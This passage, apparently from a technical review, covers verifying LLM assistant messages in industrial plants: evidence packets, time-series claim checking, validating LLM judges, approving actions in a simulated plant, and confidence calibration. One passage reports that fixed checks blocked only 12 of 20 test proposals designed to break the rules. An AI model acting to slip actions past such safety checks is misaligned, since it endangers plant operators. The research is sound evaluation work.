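The message shows two of the three readings, so its coverage is 67%. This overstates the evidence shown, because the message omits the flow, the only reading that distinguishes fouling from a loss of cooling water. The legal proposal accounts for differences in importance by weighting each claim by the risk to the user if it is wrong. If the assessor gives the two readings in the column message a weight of 1 each, and the diagnosis and the action a weight of 4 each, the unsupported share of claims rises from 2 out of 4 to 8 out of 10. Weighting the list of readings in the same way, with 4 for the flow and 1 for each of the others, would reduce coverage from 67% to 33%.

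Failure-mode tables are a natural starting point for these lists because they already give the signs of each failure. For each diagnosis, the engineer should add the reading that counts most strongly against it before seeing the assistant's message. This is a lot of work for a plant with thousands of possible faults, so a plant could begin with pairs of faults that operators are known to confuse. The lists will also miss any fault that nobody has thought of.

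*From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026), a paper on AI research assistants, argues that such tools should display contradictions instead of smoothing them over. For the column, the explanation would need one more line: "Against fouling: cooling-water flow is 140 m³/h, normally 220, with the valve fully open."

### Condition Insight: evidence packets and rule checks

IBM's Condition Insight is one of the few industrial products with a published unsupported claim rate. It summarises the condition of a machine or other asset and recommends maintenance. In *Evidence-Driven Reasoning for Industrial Maintenance Using Heterogeneous Data*, O'Donncha, Zhou and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at IBM, describe how it works and how they evaluated it.

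Ordinary software first assembles an "evidence packet" for the asset, and the LLM may use only what the packet contains. The packet includes the asset's details, summaries of its work orders, alerts, health scores, possible failure modes and the behaviour of its meters. The LLM doesn't receive the full series of meter readings. For a meter that measures a quantity such as temperature or pressure, the software calculates how unusual each reading is:

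z = (reading − average reading) ÷ standard deviation

The software records an anomaly when a reading's z, the number of standard deviations it lies above or below the average, is far enough from zero. If the column's cooling-water flow averaged 220 m³/h with a standard deviation of 10, a reading of 140 would have a z of −8. For meters that count upwards, such as those for running hours, the software checks for resets, unusual rates and long periods without change.

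The software also connects past work orders with known failure modes. It turns each description into a set of numbers representing its meaning, then matches the two groups to minimize a total penalty. Dissimilar pairs add a larger penalty, and the method can leave some descriptions unmatched.

The LLM uses the packet to write a list of insights and recommendations and to classify the asset as "Normal", "Needs attention" or "Not enough data". A separate program also classifies the asset by applying written rules to the same evidence, including rules about overdue work orders, emergency repairs and meter anomalies. When the two classifications differ, the developers use the discrepancy to find reasoning errors and refine the prompt. O'Donncha and colleagues also report that the system revises or suppresses unsupported conclusions, but they describe the classification check in the most detail.

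They ran the system on about 1,500 assets of 16 types at 14 sites. A substantial portion of the output was "Not enough data", which they regard as suitably cautious. They evaluated the output with six metrics, four of which depend on scores from an LLM judge. The judge scored each statement from 1 to 3 on several qualities.

| Metric | What it measures | How it is counted |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claim rate | Share of statements without support in the packet | Judge gives 1 for factuality |
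| High specificity rate | Share of statements that refer to concrete parts, failures or data | Judge gives 3 for specificity |
| Contradiction rate | Share of outputs that contradict themselves | Judge gives 1 for coherence |
| Redundancy rate | Share of statements that repeat another | Judge gives 1 for repetitiveness |
| Mean insight count | Average number of insights per asset | Simple count |
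| Condition agreement rate | Share of assets where the LLM's category matches the rules | Direct comparison, without the judge |

O'Donncha and colleagues varied the input and the prompt to find out which parts of the design mattered. In the plain prompt, they asked the LLM for a general assessment. In the constrained prompt, they included the criteria for each category and told the LLM to stay within the evidence and the known failure modes.

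| Prompt | Input | Unsupported claims | High specificity | Agreement with rules | Insights per asset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Raw data | 0.214 | 0.20 | 0.68 | 5.0 |
| Plain | Packet with work orders and asset details | 0.007 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 4.9 |
| Plain | Full packet | 0.003 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 4.9 |
| Constrained | Packet with work orders and asset details | 0.002 | 0.68 | 0.89 | 3.2 |
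| Constrained | Full packet | 0.008 | 0.71 | 0.91 | 3.3 |

Contradictions and repetition were close to zero throughout. These figures are from the version published by the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) in July 2026. For the constrained prompt with the full packet, O'Donncha and colleagues gave 0.91 and 0.008 in the text of an earlier preprint, but 0.89 and 0.002 in its table. The preprint's table probably repeated two values from the row above by mistake, since the ACL table matches the text.

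Giving the LLM the packet reduced unsupported claims the most. The judge found no support for about one statement in five when the LLM had raw data, compared with one in several hundred when it had the full packet and the same prompt. Part of this gap may come from the scoring, which counts a statement as unsupported if the packet contains no evidence for it. A true statement about a raw reading that the packet left out could therefore count against the LLM. The four packet results range from 0.002 to 0.008, and these differences are too small to interpret without margins of error.

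The scoring is also lenient. A statement counts as unsupported only if the judge gives it the lowest factuality score, and a partly supported statement gets a 2. "Cut feed by 15%" would therefore pass. The fouling diagnosis might pass too, because the pressure and the valve position weakly support it. The column message's unsupported claim rate would then be 25%, or zero if the diagnosis passes, compared with 50% on the strict count.

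If the packet lacked the water flow, none of the six metrics would detect the omission, because the judge can compare the statements only with the packet. The judge also gives a "completeness" score, but that depends only on the number of insights and recommendations. A packet could plausibly lack the water flow because each packet describes one asset, and O'Donncha and colleagues report that the records linking sensors to assets are often partial or ambiguous. For example, if the maintenance database lists the flow meter under the pump, the condenser's packet may not include it.

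### Agreement with the developers' own rules

The rise in agreement from 0.70 to 0.91 shows that the LLM followed the criteria much more often when the prompt contained them. This is useful, since a model that ignored its instructions would be hard to manage, but it doesn't show that the categories were right. The developers used the same criteria in the prompt and the rules, so an error in them would affect both. If the criteria omitted low cooling-water flow, both could label a condenser "Normal" while its water supply failed.

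The 9% of cases where the constrained LLM departed from the rules are just as hard to interpret, because the LLM may have made a mistake or detected something the rules missed. The rules would also score 100% against themselves, so agreement with them can't show what the LLM adds. Testing the categories would require comparing them with what inspectors later found in the machines.

Evidence from the people who use the system is limited to remarks and estimates. O'Donncha and colleagues say that practitioners preferred explanations of "why" and "what next" to raw alerts, and that they overrode the system mainly because of local knowledge or planned changes. Practitioners estimated that reviewing one asset by hand takes 20 to 30 minutes, while the system writes its summary in 15 to 30 seconds, not counting the time a person needs to check it. O'Donncha and colleagues report no controlled test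 in which practitioners assessed the same assets with and without the system, so it is unknown whether the linked evidence helped them catch wrong insights.

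## Checking claims about sensor data, and the models that do the checking

An assessor can check a claim about a work order by reading the work order. Checking a claim such as "pressure is rising 0.01 bar a minute" requires calculating a rate, because the data historian stores only readings and their times. Someone has to choose which readings to use, and that choice can determine whether the claim is true.

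### From a sentence to a calculation

Suppose the historian holds these readings for the column:

| Minutes ago | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overhead pressure (bar) | 1.07 | 1.08 | 1.10 | 1.09 | 1.11 | 1.12 |

The quickest calculation divides the total change by the time: (1.12 − 1.07) ÷ 5 = 0.01 bar a minute. It uses only the first and last readings, so an error in either one distorts the result. A least-squares fit uses all six by finding the straight line that lies closest to them:

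slope = Σ(t − mean t)(p − mean p) ÷ Σ(t − mean t)²

Here t is time and p is pressure. The slope is 0.165 ÷ 17.5, or 0.0094 bar a minute, which rounds to 0.01. The assessor also has to choose a tolerance. At 10%, the claim passes because the calculated rate is about 6% below the stated one.

The message should state its time window. Suppose the pressure stayed at 1.00 bar until 12 minutes ago. Over the last hour it has risen by only 0.002 bar a minute on average. At that rate, the trip would be 90 minutes away instead of 18. *TSVer* (2025), a benchmark for checking claims against time series, has a model list the relevant series and time ranges before giving a verdict.

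Units can cause errors even when the number is right. A rate of 0.01 bar a minute equals 0.6 bar an hour, and software can convert between them if the historian records the unit. It is easier to confuse absolute pressure with gauge pressure, which is measured from atmospheric pressure. An absolute pressure of 1.12 bar is a gauge pressure of only about 0.11 bar.

Sampling matters because many data historians save space by storing a new value only when the reading has changed by a set amount. If that amount were 0.05 bar, the column's pressure would appear flat for five minutes and then jump. A calculation over the last two minutes could show no rise.

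Stored readings can also be wrong. In the simulated plant that Vyas and Mercangöz built, one fault makes a reactor pressure sensor read 1.2 bar too low. The ordinary controls act on the false reading, while the simulated safety system uses the true pressure. If the column's sensor consistently read 0.05 bar too low, the calculated slope would still be right, but the true pressure would be 1.17 bar, already above the alarm limit, and the trip would be 13 minutes away. A second sensor could reveal this error, which a more careful calculation on the first sensor's data would miss.

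Whether a claim about a threshold is true may depend on earlier readings. Alarms usually have hysteresis, which means they switch off at a different value from the one that switched them on. A high-pressure alarm that sounds at 1.15 bar might clear only below 1.13 bar. At 1.14 bar it could be on or off, so software has to check the alarm log as well as the current reading.

The time to the trip is the remaining margin divided by the rate: (1.30 − 1.12) ÷ 0.01 = 18 minutes. This assumes that the rise continues at the same rate and that no other limit causes a trip first. In Vyas and Mercangöz's simulation, when the condenser lost most of its cooling and nobody intervened, the plant tripped after about 13 minutes. A low level in the drum that collects the condensed liquid caused the trip, not high pressure, so an assistant that tracked only the pressure would have given the operator the wrong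 deadline.

### Claims about causes

None of these calculations can confirm that fouling is causing the rise, because the pressure would rise in the same way after a pump failure. Vyas and Mercangöz's condenser model has a single effectiveness factor for cooling, and the pressure rises when that factor falls, whatever the cause.

Software can check what a diagnosis implies against sensor data. If the diagnosis is fouling alone, a cooling-water flow of 140 m³/h fails the check, because fouling alone wouldn't reduce the flow that far. The low flow doesn't prove that the pump has failed, since a blocked strainer could also cause it. The pump's running signal would help distinguish the two causes.

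"Cutting feed will stop the rise" is also a causal claim. Past readings can't settle it, because they don't show what would happen after the cut. An engineer could test it on a simulator beforehand, or the operator could cut the feed and watch the pressure. If the pressure steadied, that would only weakly support fouling as the cause, because sending less vapour to the condenser would help whichever fault had reduced its cooling.

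Diagnosis is difficult even with good data. Vyas and Mercangöz compared how three methods ranked possible faults at the first confirmed sign of trouble in 20 fault scenarios. Fixed rules put a true fault first in 14 scenarios, GPT-5 nano in 15 and GPT-5 mini in 18. All three methods included a true fault in their top three every time. Most errors involved faults with similar early symptoms, such as a restricted vent and a faulty pressure sensor.

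### How well language models read a trend

If nobody has written software for these checks, a developer might ask an LLM to compare the message with the readings, but recent results give reasons for caution. In *Do Time-Series QA Systems Read the Time Series?*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) examined the rationales of two models trained to answer questions about time series, TimeOmni-1 and TimeOmni-VL. GPT-5.6 Sol, used as a judge, rated only about half of the rationales' numerical claims as supported by the data.

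The judge also assessed each rationale as a whole in three ways:

| Share of rationales that passed | TimeOmni-1 | TimeOmni-VL |
|---|---|---|
| The stated facts match the data | 2.1% | 11.2% |
| The reasoning follows from the stated facts | 27.3% | 34.3% |
| The conclusion matches the model's final answer | 64.0% | 92.2% |

One rationale correctly gave the sizes of two swings as 14 and 7.29 but described the second as larger. Every number was right and the final answer agreed with the rationale, so a plant needs to check the comparison as well as the numbers to catch this kind of error.

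Chen and colleagues also tested whether four such models used the readings at all. When they removed the readings from questions about anomalies, each model gave the same answer to every question. Removing the readings from questions about patterns changed nearly half of TimeOmni-VL's answers but barely changed its accuracy, which was 58.4% with the readings and 58.9% without them. All four models are fairly small, so the results don't show how the strongest LLMs would do.

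An LLM can also write a program to analyse the data. In *Can LLM Coding Agents Reason About Time Series?*, Rechtorík, Dušek and Kasner (2026) gave multiple-choice questions to gpt-oss-120b, whose weights are publicly available. On one set, it answered 65% correctly from the raw numbers, 70% by writing code and 78% with both. On a harder set, it scored 56%, 63% and 66%. Another model did worse with code alone than with the raw numbers. The versions that wrote code often chose a suitable method but misread its result.

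An assistant could avoid some of these errors by leaving the arithmetic to tested software. The LLM would write each numerical claim in a fixed form giving the sensor, time window, type of calculation and stated value. A program would then fetch the readings, do the calculation and compare the result with the stated value. The LLM might still choose the wrong sensor or window, but an engineer could see which one it chose.

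### TSQueryBench

Explanations in ordinary language don't always fit a fixed form, so it would be useful to know whether LLMs can judge them. *TSQueryBench* (Sivalingam, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 500 synthetic series of 100 to 500 readings, 50 for each of ten question types, such as finding a spike, comparing two trends or noticing a change in variability.

A program wrote three explanations for each series. The correct one used the true values. The partly correct one described the right pattern but changed each number by up to 15% in either direction. The incorrect one denied the pattern, put it in the wrong place or made a similar error. Six LLMs each had to write their own explanation, pick the best of the three, and label single explanations as correct, partly correct or incorrect. A person graded the LLMs' own explanations.

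| Model | Wrote a correct explanation | Picked the best of three | Labelled explanations correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 8B | 0.38 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| Gemma-4 31B | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 0.30 | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 0.13 | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| LLaMA-3.1 8B | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| Chance | – | 0.33 | 0.33 |

All six models were better at picking a correct explanation than at writing one. On changes in variability, no model wrote a correct explanation more than 4% of the time, but Qwen picked the correct one 62% of the time. Sivalingam and colleagues conclude that LLMs with a scoring rubric can judge such explanations reliably.

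That conclusion is too strong. The three labels were equally common, so a model that always gave the same label would have scored 0.33. LLaMA scored below that and Claude 3 Haiku barely above it. Even Qwen mislabelled more than a quarter of the explanations. The comparison with writing is also uneven, because a judge only has to recognise the right number, which a writer has to produce.

The wording may have helped the judges too. The program deliberately made the incorrect explanations long and hedged. In a published example, the correct explanation has "a clear anomaly" where the partly correct one has only "an anomaly". A model could use such cues without checking the readings. Qwen's results give some reason to suspect that the wording helped. It was the best judge, but when asked to find all the anomalies in a series, it gave the right number only 12% of the time, compared with 45% for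 Gemma-4 31B. Giving the judges the same explanations without the series, as Chen and colleagues did with their questions, would show how much the wording helped.

The test did not include the strongest models of 2026, which may be much better judges. The synthetic series also had no stuck sensors or data gaps, which an industrial checker would have to handle.

### Validating a judge against experts

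Before using an LLM judge, a plant should compare the judge's verdicts on the plant's own messages with those of experts. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) notes that the order in which a judge sees two answers can affect its choice, and that judges tend to favour text that they wrote themselves or that resembles familiar text. An assessor can test for the order effect by swapping the answers, and can reduce this favouritism by using a judge from a different model family. Checking that a judge repeats its verdicts is not enough, because a very consistent judge can still disagree with people.

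The simplest measure is the share of verdicts on which the judge and the experts agree. It can be misleading when most messages are good. Suppose experts approve 90 of 100 messages about the column and reject 10. The judge approves 88 of the 90 good messages but also 8 of the 10 bad ones:

| | Experts approve | Experts reject |
|---|---|---|
| Judge approves | 88 | 8 |
| Judge rejects | 2 | 2 |

They agree on 90 messages, or 90%. A judge that approved everything without reading it would do equally well. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

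kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The judge approves 96% of the messages and the experts approve 90%. If their verdicts were unrelated, they would both approve 0.96 × 0.90 = 86.4% and both reject 0.04 × 0.10 = 0.4%, for a chance agreement of 86.8%. Their observed agreement is 90.0%, so kappa is (0.900 − 0.868) ÷ (1 − 0.868), or 0.24. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

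Kappa combines two kinds of error that have different consequences in a control room. The false approval rate is the share of bad messages that the judge approves, here 8 out of 10. The false rejection rate is the share of good messages that it rejects, here 2 out of 90. A false approval can send an operator after the wrong fault on advice that appears to have been checked, while a false rejection withholds useful advice.

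*Beyond Case Law* (2026) gives real figures for a judge that graded answers to legal questions. The judge agreed with human raters 88.3% of the time, slightly less than the invented judge's 90%, but its kappa, calculated from the published results, is 0.74. It approved only 3% of the answers that people considered wrong and rejected 15% of those they considered right. For safety-related messages, it would be far better than the invented judge.

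Other judges have been much more lenient. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 LLMs judge feedback on 366 faulty programs written by school students. Most of the LLMs approved over 96% of the valid feedback but typically caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so their overall accuracy still looked high. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid feedback, 53.5%, but also approved the smallest share of valid feedback, 83.8%.

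Combining judges helped only a little. With a majority vote, the 14 LLMs caught 19.2% of the invalid feedback. When any four votes were enough to reject an item, they caught 30.9%. Jain and colleagues had more success in estimating the overall share of valid feedback, because known error rates allow a correction:

share approved = share valid × valid approval rate + share invalid × false approval rate

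Suppose a judge approves 90% of a plant assistant's messages, and tests have shown that it approves 96% of good messages and 75% of bad ones. Then about 71% of the messages are good. This estimate is sensitive to the judge's error rates, and would be 77% if the judge approved 70% of bad messages instead. The correction also assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates for every model it grades, and it doesn't identify which messages are bad. The same caution applies to low error rates measured by a judge, including the unsupported claim rates for IBM's Condition Insight.

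Experts need to see enough bad messages to measure false approvals. *LLMpedia* (2026) sampled equal numbers of each verdict from its judge and reported agreement separately for each. A plant could do the same if it then weighted the results by how common each verdict was. Suppose a judge approves 950 messages and rejects 50. Experts check 50 of the approved messages and find 3 bad ones, which suggests about 57 among all 950. They also check the 50 rejected messages and find 40 bad ones. The judge therefore approved about 57 of 97 bad messages, or 59%, though this estimate is rough because it depends on only three errors.

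The experts should ideally decide on the right answer before they see the judge's verdict. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) ranks an independent answer prepared by experts as the strongest form of validation, above having experts rate the same outputs or review a sample of verdicts afterwards. Only eight of the 49 studies it covered tested for a specific named bias. For the column, an engineer could record "loss of cooling water" from the trends alone, then compare that diagnosis with the message and the judge's verdict.

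Experts also disagree with each other, so evaluations should report how well the experts agree alongside the judge's agreement with them. Rechtorík and colleagues chose a judge that agreed with their manual labels 90.3% of the time, while their two annotators had a kappa of 0.565. These figures can't be compared directly because only kappa is corrected for chance. Averaging can also make the comparison misleading. In *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026), a judge's scores matched the average human score better than individual people's scores matched each other, probably because averaging reduced the differences between people.

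Some evaluations don't compare the judging model with people. In *From Plots to Words*, Keleşoğlu, Sobczak and Domańska (2026) reported a 32% improvement in explanations of computing demand, with GPT-5.4 as the only judge. They describe its judgments as an early-stage proxy for human assessment.

### Approving actions in a simulated plant

A judge might also approve or reject an action before it reaches the plant. Vyas and Mercangöz compared five ways of doing this on their simulated reactor and distillation column, using 20 scenarios with one to three faults each. Without an LLM, 18 scenarios ended in a plant stop, usually a trip.

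In every version, an LLM proposed up to three commands, such as starting a standby pump or reducing the feed. Software first confirmed that the control system could carry them out. The validation step then differed:

- **No validation.** The system applied the commands.
- **LLM judge.** A second call to the same LLM approved or rejected them.
- **Digital twin.** A copy of the simulator predicted the next 30 minutes.
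- **Fixed checks.** Rules examined the evidence cited, the hazard addressed, the authority to act and the procedure followed.
- **Fixed checks with projection.** The system added a 30-minute prediction to the fixed checks.

The table shows the number of plant stops out of 20. In the last row, GPT-5 nano could act every five minutes while the fault remained, and an LLM diagnosed the fault. In the other rows, the system made decisions less often and used fixed rules to diagnose the fault.

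| LLM | No validation | LLM judge | Digital twin | Fixed checks | Fixed checks with projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 9 |
| Mistral 7B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-5 nano | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| GPT-5 nano, repeated decisions | 9 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 6 |

The fixed checks made the biggest difference for Llama, the smallest model. For the other three, the choice of validation changed the number of stops by at most two, except when GPT-5 nano made repeated decisions. The LLM judge worsened the result in two of the five rows and improved it in one. Each combination ran only once per scenario, so a difference of one or two stops could be due to chance.

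Without validation, Llama took no action in the four scenarios where a single pump failed. With the fixed checks, it started the standby pump within 2.5 minutes. Rejecting bad actions can't fully explain this improvement, because a filter can't create a command that the model never proposed. Vyas and Mercangöz suggest that the structured record required by the checks, and the feedback after a rejection, may have guided Llama to a usable command. The fixed checks also came with an LLM planning step, so the experiment can't separate these effects.

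The LLM judge was the same model that proposed each action, so if it misunderstood the fault, it could repeat the mistake in its review. The results might differ with a stronger judge from another model family. When a test program submitted 20 proposals designed to break the rules, the fixed checks blocked only 12.

Predicting the consequences of an action can reveal errors that rules miss. In one scenario, a drum was leaking and GPT-5 nano, without validation, lowered the target for its liquid level. That drained the drum faster, and the plant stopped about 13 minutes after the leak began instead of about 36. With the digital twin, the system chose actions that kept enough liquid in the drum until the leak ended. But the twin copied the simulated plant exactly, including its faults, and no real plant could have such a twin. The simulation also paused during each decision. Mistral took nearly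 seven minutes per decision with the digital twin, and in a running plant that would use more than a third of the 18 minutes before the column trips.

This test evaluated actions in a simulation and involved no operators. The number of plant stops doesn't show whether a person would have understood the reasons for an action. The feed cut recommended for the column might pass every fixed check, since the pressure readings are real and the procedure calls for a cut. It could also pass a simulator check if an engineer had set up the simulator with a fouled condenser and a working pump, because the simulator would then contain the same mistake as the diagnosis.

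## Stating uncertainty so that it can be used

Software checks can miss a wrong diagnosis, so the operator still needs to know how much doubt remains. The only indication in the message is "80% confidence", with no explanation of what the assistant is confident about.

### Four readings of one percentage

| What is uncertain | What 80% would mean | What the operator could do |
|---|---|---|
| The cause | Fouling is the true cause in 8 of 10 cases with these readings | Look at a reading that separates fouling from the alternatives |
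| The sensor | The pressure reading has an 80% chance of being accurate | Compare it with a second sensor |
| The model's familiarity with the situation | There is an 80% chance that this case resembles those on which the developers built and tested the assistant | Set the advice aside and diagnose the fault independently |
| The action | A 15% feed cut has an 80% chance of keeping the pressure below 1.30 bar | Prepare a second action in case the first fails |

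These probabilities can be very different in the same case. Suppose fouling and a loss of cooling water are equally likely, and the feed cut would prevent a trip in 90% of fouling cases and 70% of cooling-water failures. The chance that the action works is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7, or 80%, although a diagnosis of fouling has only a 50% chance of being right. An operator who took the 80% to refer to the diagnosis would have little reason to check the pump.

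*Communicating Uncertainty in Machine Learning Explanations* (Mehdiyev, Majlatow and Fettke, 2023) uses the common distinction between aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from inherent variability, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge. More information can reduce only the epistemic part. In the column, most of the doubt about the cause is epistemic, and the operator could remove much of it by opening the cooling-water flow trend.

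### Where the number comes from

The simplest way to get a confidence figure is to ask the LLM for one. In the usual set-up, as described in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), the model writes its reasoning, then its answer, then a number that depends on both. The diagnosis is therefore already in the input when the model generates the number, as it is when the model writes a rationale afterwards. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) suspect that this makes an LLM sound too sure of its answer. The figure can also be very coarse. When Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models for about 800 probability estimates each in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, GPT-4o and three others gave only rounded numbers.

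Another method uses the probabilities that the LLM computes as it writes. An LLM produces text in tokens (words or parts of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. If the assistant chooses from a lettered list of causes, software can read the letters' probabilities and rescale them to add up to 100%. Suppose fouling gets 0.48, loss of cooling water 0.10 and the remaining causes a total of 0.02. These add up to 0.60, so the rescaled figure for fouling is 0.48 ÷ 0.60, or 80%. For free-text answers, Steyvers and colleagues asked the model whether its own answer was true and read the probability of "true".

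Vendors of the leading models often don't reveal token probabilities, and further training can distort them. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) cites evidence that, for models trained on human feedback, confidence stated in words can be more reliable than token probabilities. Steyvers and colleagues cite earlier work that found stated confidence less accurate than token probabilities, so a plant with access to both would have to compare them on its own cases.

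A developer can also run the same prompt many times and count the answers. If 16 of 20 runs give "fouling", the agreement is 80%. This detects inconsistent answers, but not an error that every run shares. If every prompt includes the misleading March work order, the assistant might diagnose fouling in 18 of 20 runs and report 90% confidence in the wrong cause. Twenty runs also take about 20 times as much computation as one.

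The last option is a separate predictor, such as a program that learns from past recommendations how often each type of diagnosis proved right. It needs a record of confirmed causes, which a new installation doesn't have, and it provides little information about faults missing from that record.

When an LLM describes another program's forecast, the uncertainty figure can come from that program. Mehdiyev and colleagues used a neural network to predict how long steps in a factory would take. They ran each prediction at least 50 times with randomly chosen parts of the network switched off, and used the spread of the results as the uncertainty. For one cutting step, the network predicted 155 minutes, and 95% of the runs fell between about 71 and 200 minutes. The software also labelled each prediction's uncertainty low, medium or high by comparing its spread with those in the training data. If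 "high" means the top quarter, as in their example, a quarter of the training cases will get that label even if every prediction is excellent.

The LLM then has to convey the figure to the reader, and it is hard to tell from the text alone whether it has. Keleşoğlu and colleagues measured how much the 100 decision trees in their forecasting program disagreed, and gave the result to the LLM that wrote the explanations. An LLM judge gave these explanations the maximum score of 2.00 for awareness of uncertainty. But explanations written from the forecast values alone scored 1.80, so an LLM can evidently sound suitably cautious without being given any measure of uncertainty.

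### Calibration, the Brier score and ranking

Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and the observed share of correct answers. Suppose a plant collects 50 diagnoses to which the assistant gave 80% confidence, and inspections show that 30 of them, or 60%, were right. The calibration gap is 20 percentage points. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 46% to 72%, so 50 cases are enough to show that 80% is too high but not to determine the correct figure precisely.

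An assistant that states several levels of confidence has a gap at each one. The expected calibration error averages them:

expected calibration error = Σ (share of cases at each level) × |share correct − stated confidence|

Researchers usually group nearby confidence figures into bins, and the result depends on how many bins they choose. The Brier score avoids bins by measuring the error of each statement separately:

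Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the diagnosis was right and 0 if it was wrong, so lower scores are better. For the 50 diagnoses:

stated at 80%: (30 × 0.2² + 20 × 0.8²) ÷ 50 = 0.28

stated at 60%: (30 × 0.4² + 20 × 0.6²) ÷ 50 = 0.24

The assistant's 80% scored worse than stating 50% every time, which would have scored 0.25. Over many cases, the best Brier score comes from stating the true probability, so a vendor can't improve the score by overstating or understating confidence.

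Changing the label to 60% makes it match the accuracy, but it doesn't help the operator tell the 30 right diagnoses from the 20 wrong ones. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* notes more generally that a constant confidence equal to the overall accuracy has zero calibration error but gives right and wrong answers the same score.

A separate measure, the area under the curve (AUC, also called AUROC), is needed for how well stated confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The next table compares four ways of stating confidence in the same 50 diagnoses.

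| What the assistant states | Calibration error | Brier score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% for all 50 | 20 points | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| 60% for all 50 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 80% for 30 diagnoses (24 right) and 30% for the other 20 (6 right) | 0 | 0.18 | 0.75 |
| 95% for the same 30 and 85% for the same 20 | 31 points | 0.31 | 0.75 |

The assistant that states 95% and 85% has the worst calibration error and Brier score, but an engineer could correct its figures. Its past recommendations were right 80% of the time when it stated 95% and 30% of the time when it stated 85%, so software can substitute those rates before the message appears. The same kind of correction can change a constant 80% to a constant 60%, but it can't separate the recommendations that are more likely to be right from the rest. A plant should therefore ask a vendor for the AUC, which measures that separation, as well as the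 calibration error.

### How well current models are calibrated

No study reviewed here measured the calibration of an LLM diagnosing faults in a working plant. The recent evidence comes from exam questions, trivia and mathematics.

In a preregistered analysis, Michael and colleagues tested models released in 2024 and 2025. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on hard material, such as logic questions from a law-school entrance test, and mostly underconfident on easy material. People show the same pattern. One explanation is that confidence falls less than accuracy as tasks get harder. If plant assistants behave the same way, they will overstate their confidence most on difficult faults, when operators most need a warning.

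To vary difficulty without changing the subject, the researchers also asked the models to guess a person's age at death from their sex and current age, and to state the chance that the guess was within a certain number of years. They took the true probabilities from official US life tables. When the guess had to be within one year, the models stated an average chance of 34.2%, but the true figure was 9.6%. Over the whole test, the five models sold as reasoning models had an average calibration error of 3.7 points, compared with 15.0 for the six ordinary chat models. The two groups guessed almost equally well, so they differed mainly in how well they judged their chances of being right.

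*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 more recent models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, asking each question three times. The questions covered physical scenarios, calculations, the exact words of well-known books, and facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Someone guessing among four options and always stating 25% would expect a Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best scores, both 0.103. Five of the 15 models scored worse than the guesser, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was last with 0.367, although it was among Google's newest models.

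Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right 82.7% of the time. Stating 82.7% confidence for every question would have given it a Brier score of 0.143. Its actual score was lower, so its confidence did help separate right answers from wrong ones. Some of that was probably easy, because a model clearly has no way to determine some facts, such as the colour of a kiosk. Telling a sound fouling diagnosis from an unsound one is harder, because the two may look alike. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105, but one person is a weak basis for comparing models with people.

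In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) gave the strongest model in these studies, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, a far harder task. They had it select 100 unsolved geometry conjectures that it rated itself at least 50% likely to settle, and state a probability for each. After an audit removed 13, the model attempted the other 87. Its stated probabilities predicted which attempts would succeed better than chance, with an AUC of 0.714, but not nearly well enough to rely on alone.

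### How people respond to expressed doubt

A well-calibrated statement is only useful if readers act on it sensibly. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested this in *I'm Not Sure, But* with 404 US crowd workers, who each answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, based on real answers from Microsoft's Copilot. Half of these answers were wrong. For some participants, half of the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or in general terms ("It's not clear, but it seems...").

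| What participants saw | Share of correct final answers |
|---|---|
| No AI answers | 74.2% |
| AI answers without hedges | 63.9% |
| AI answers, half with a general hedge | 67.9% |
| AI answers, half with a first-person hedge | 72.8% |

Only the first-person hedge produced a statistically significant improvement over unhedged answers, but it also made people less willing to use the system. Even with hedges, participants who used the AI did no better than those without it, who mostly searched the internet. This is unsurprising because the AI was wrong half the time.

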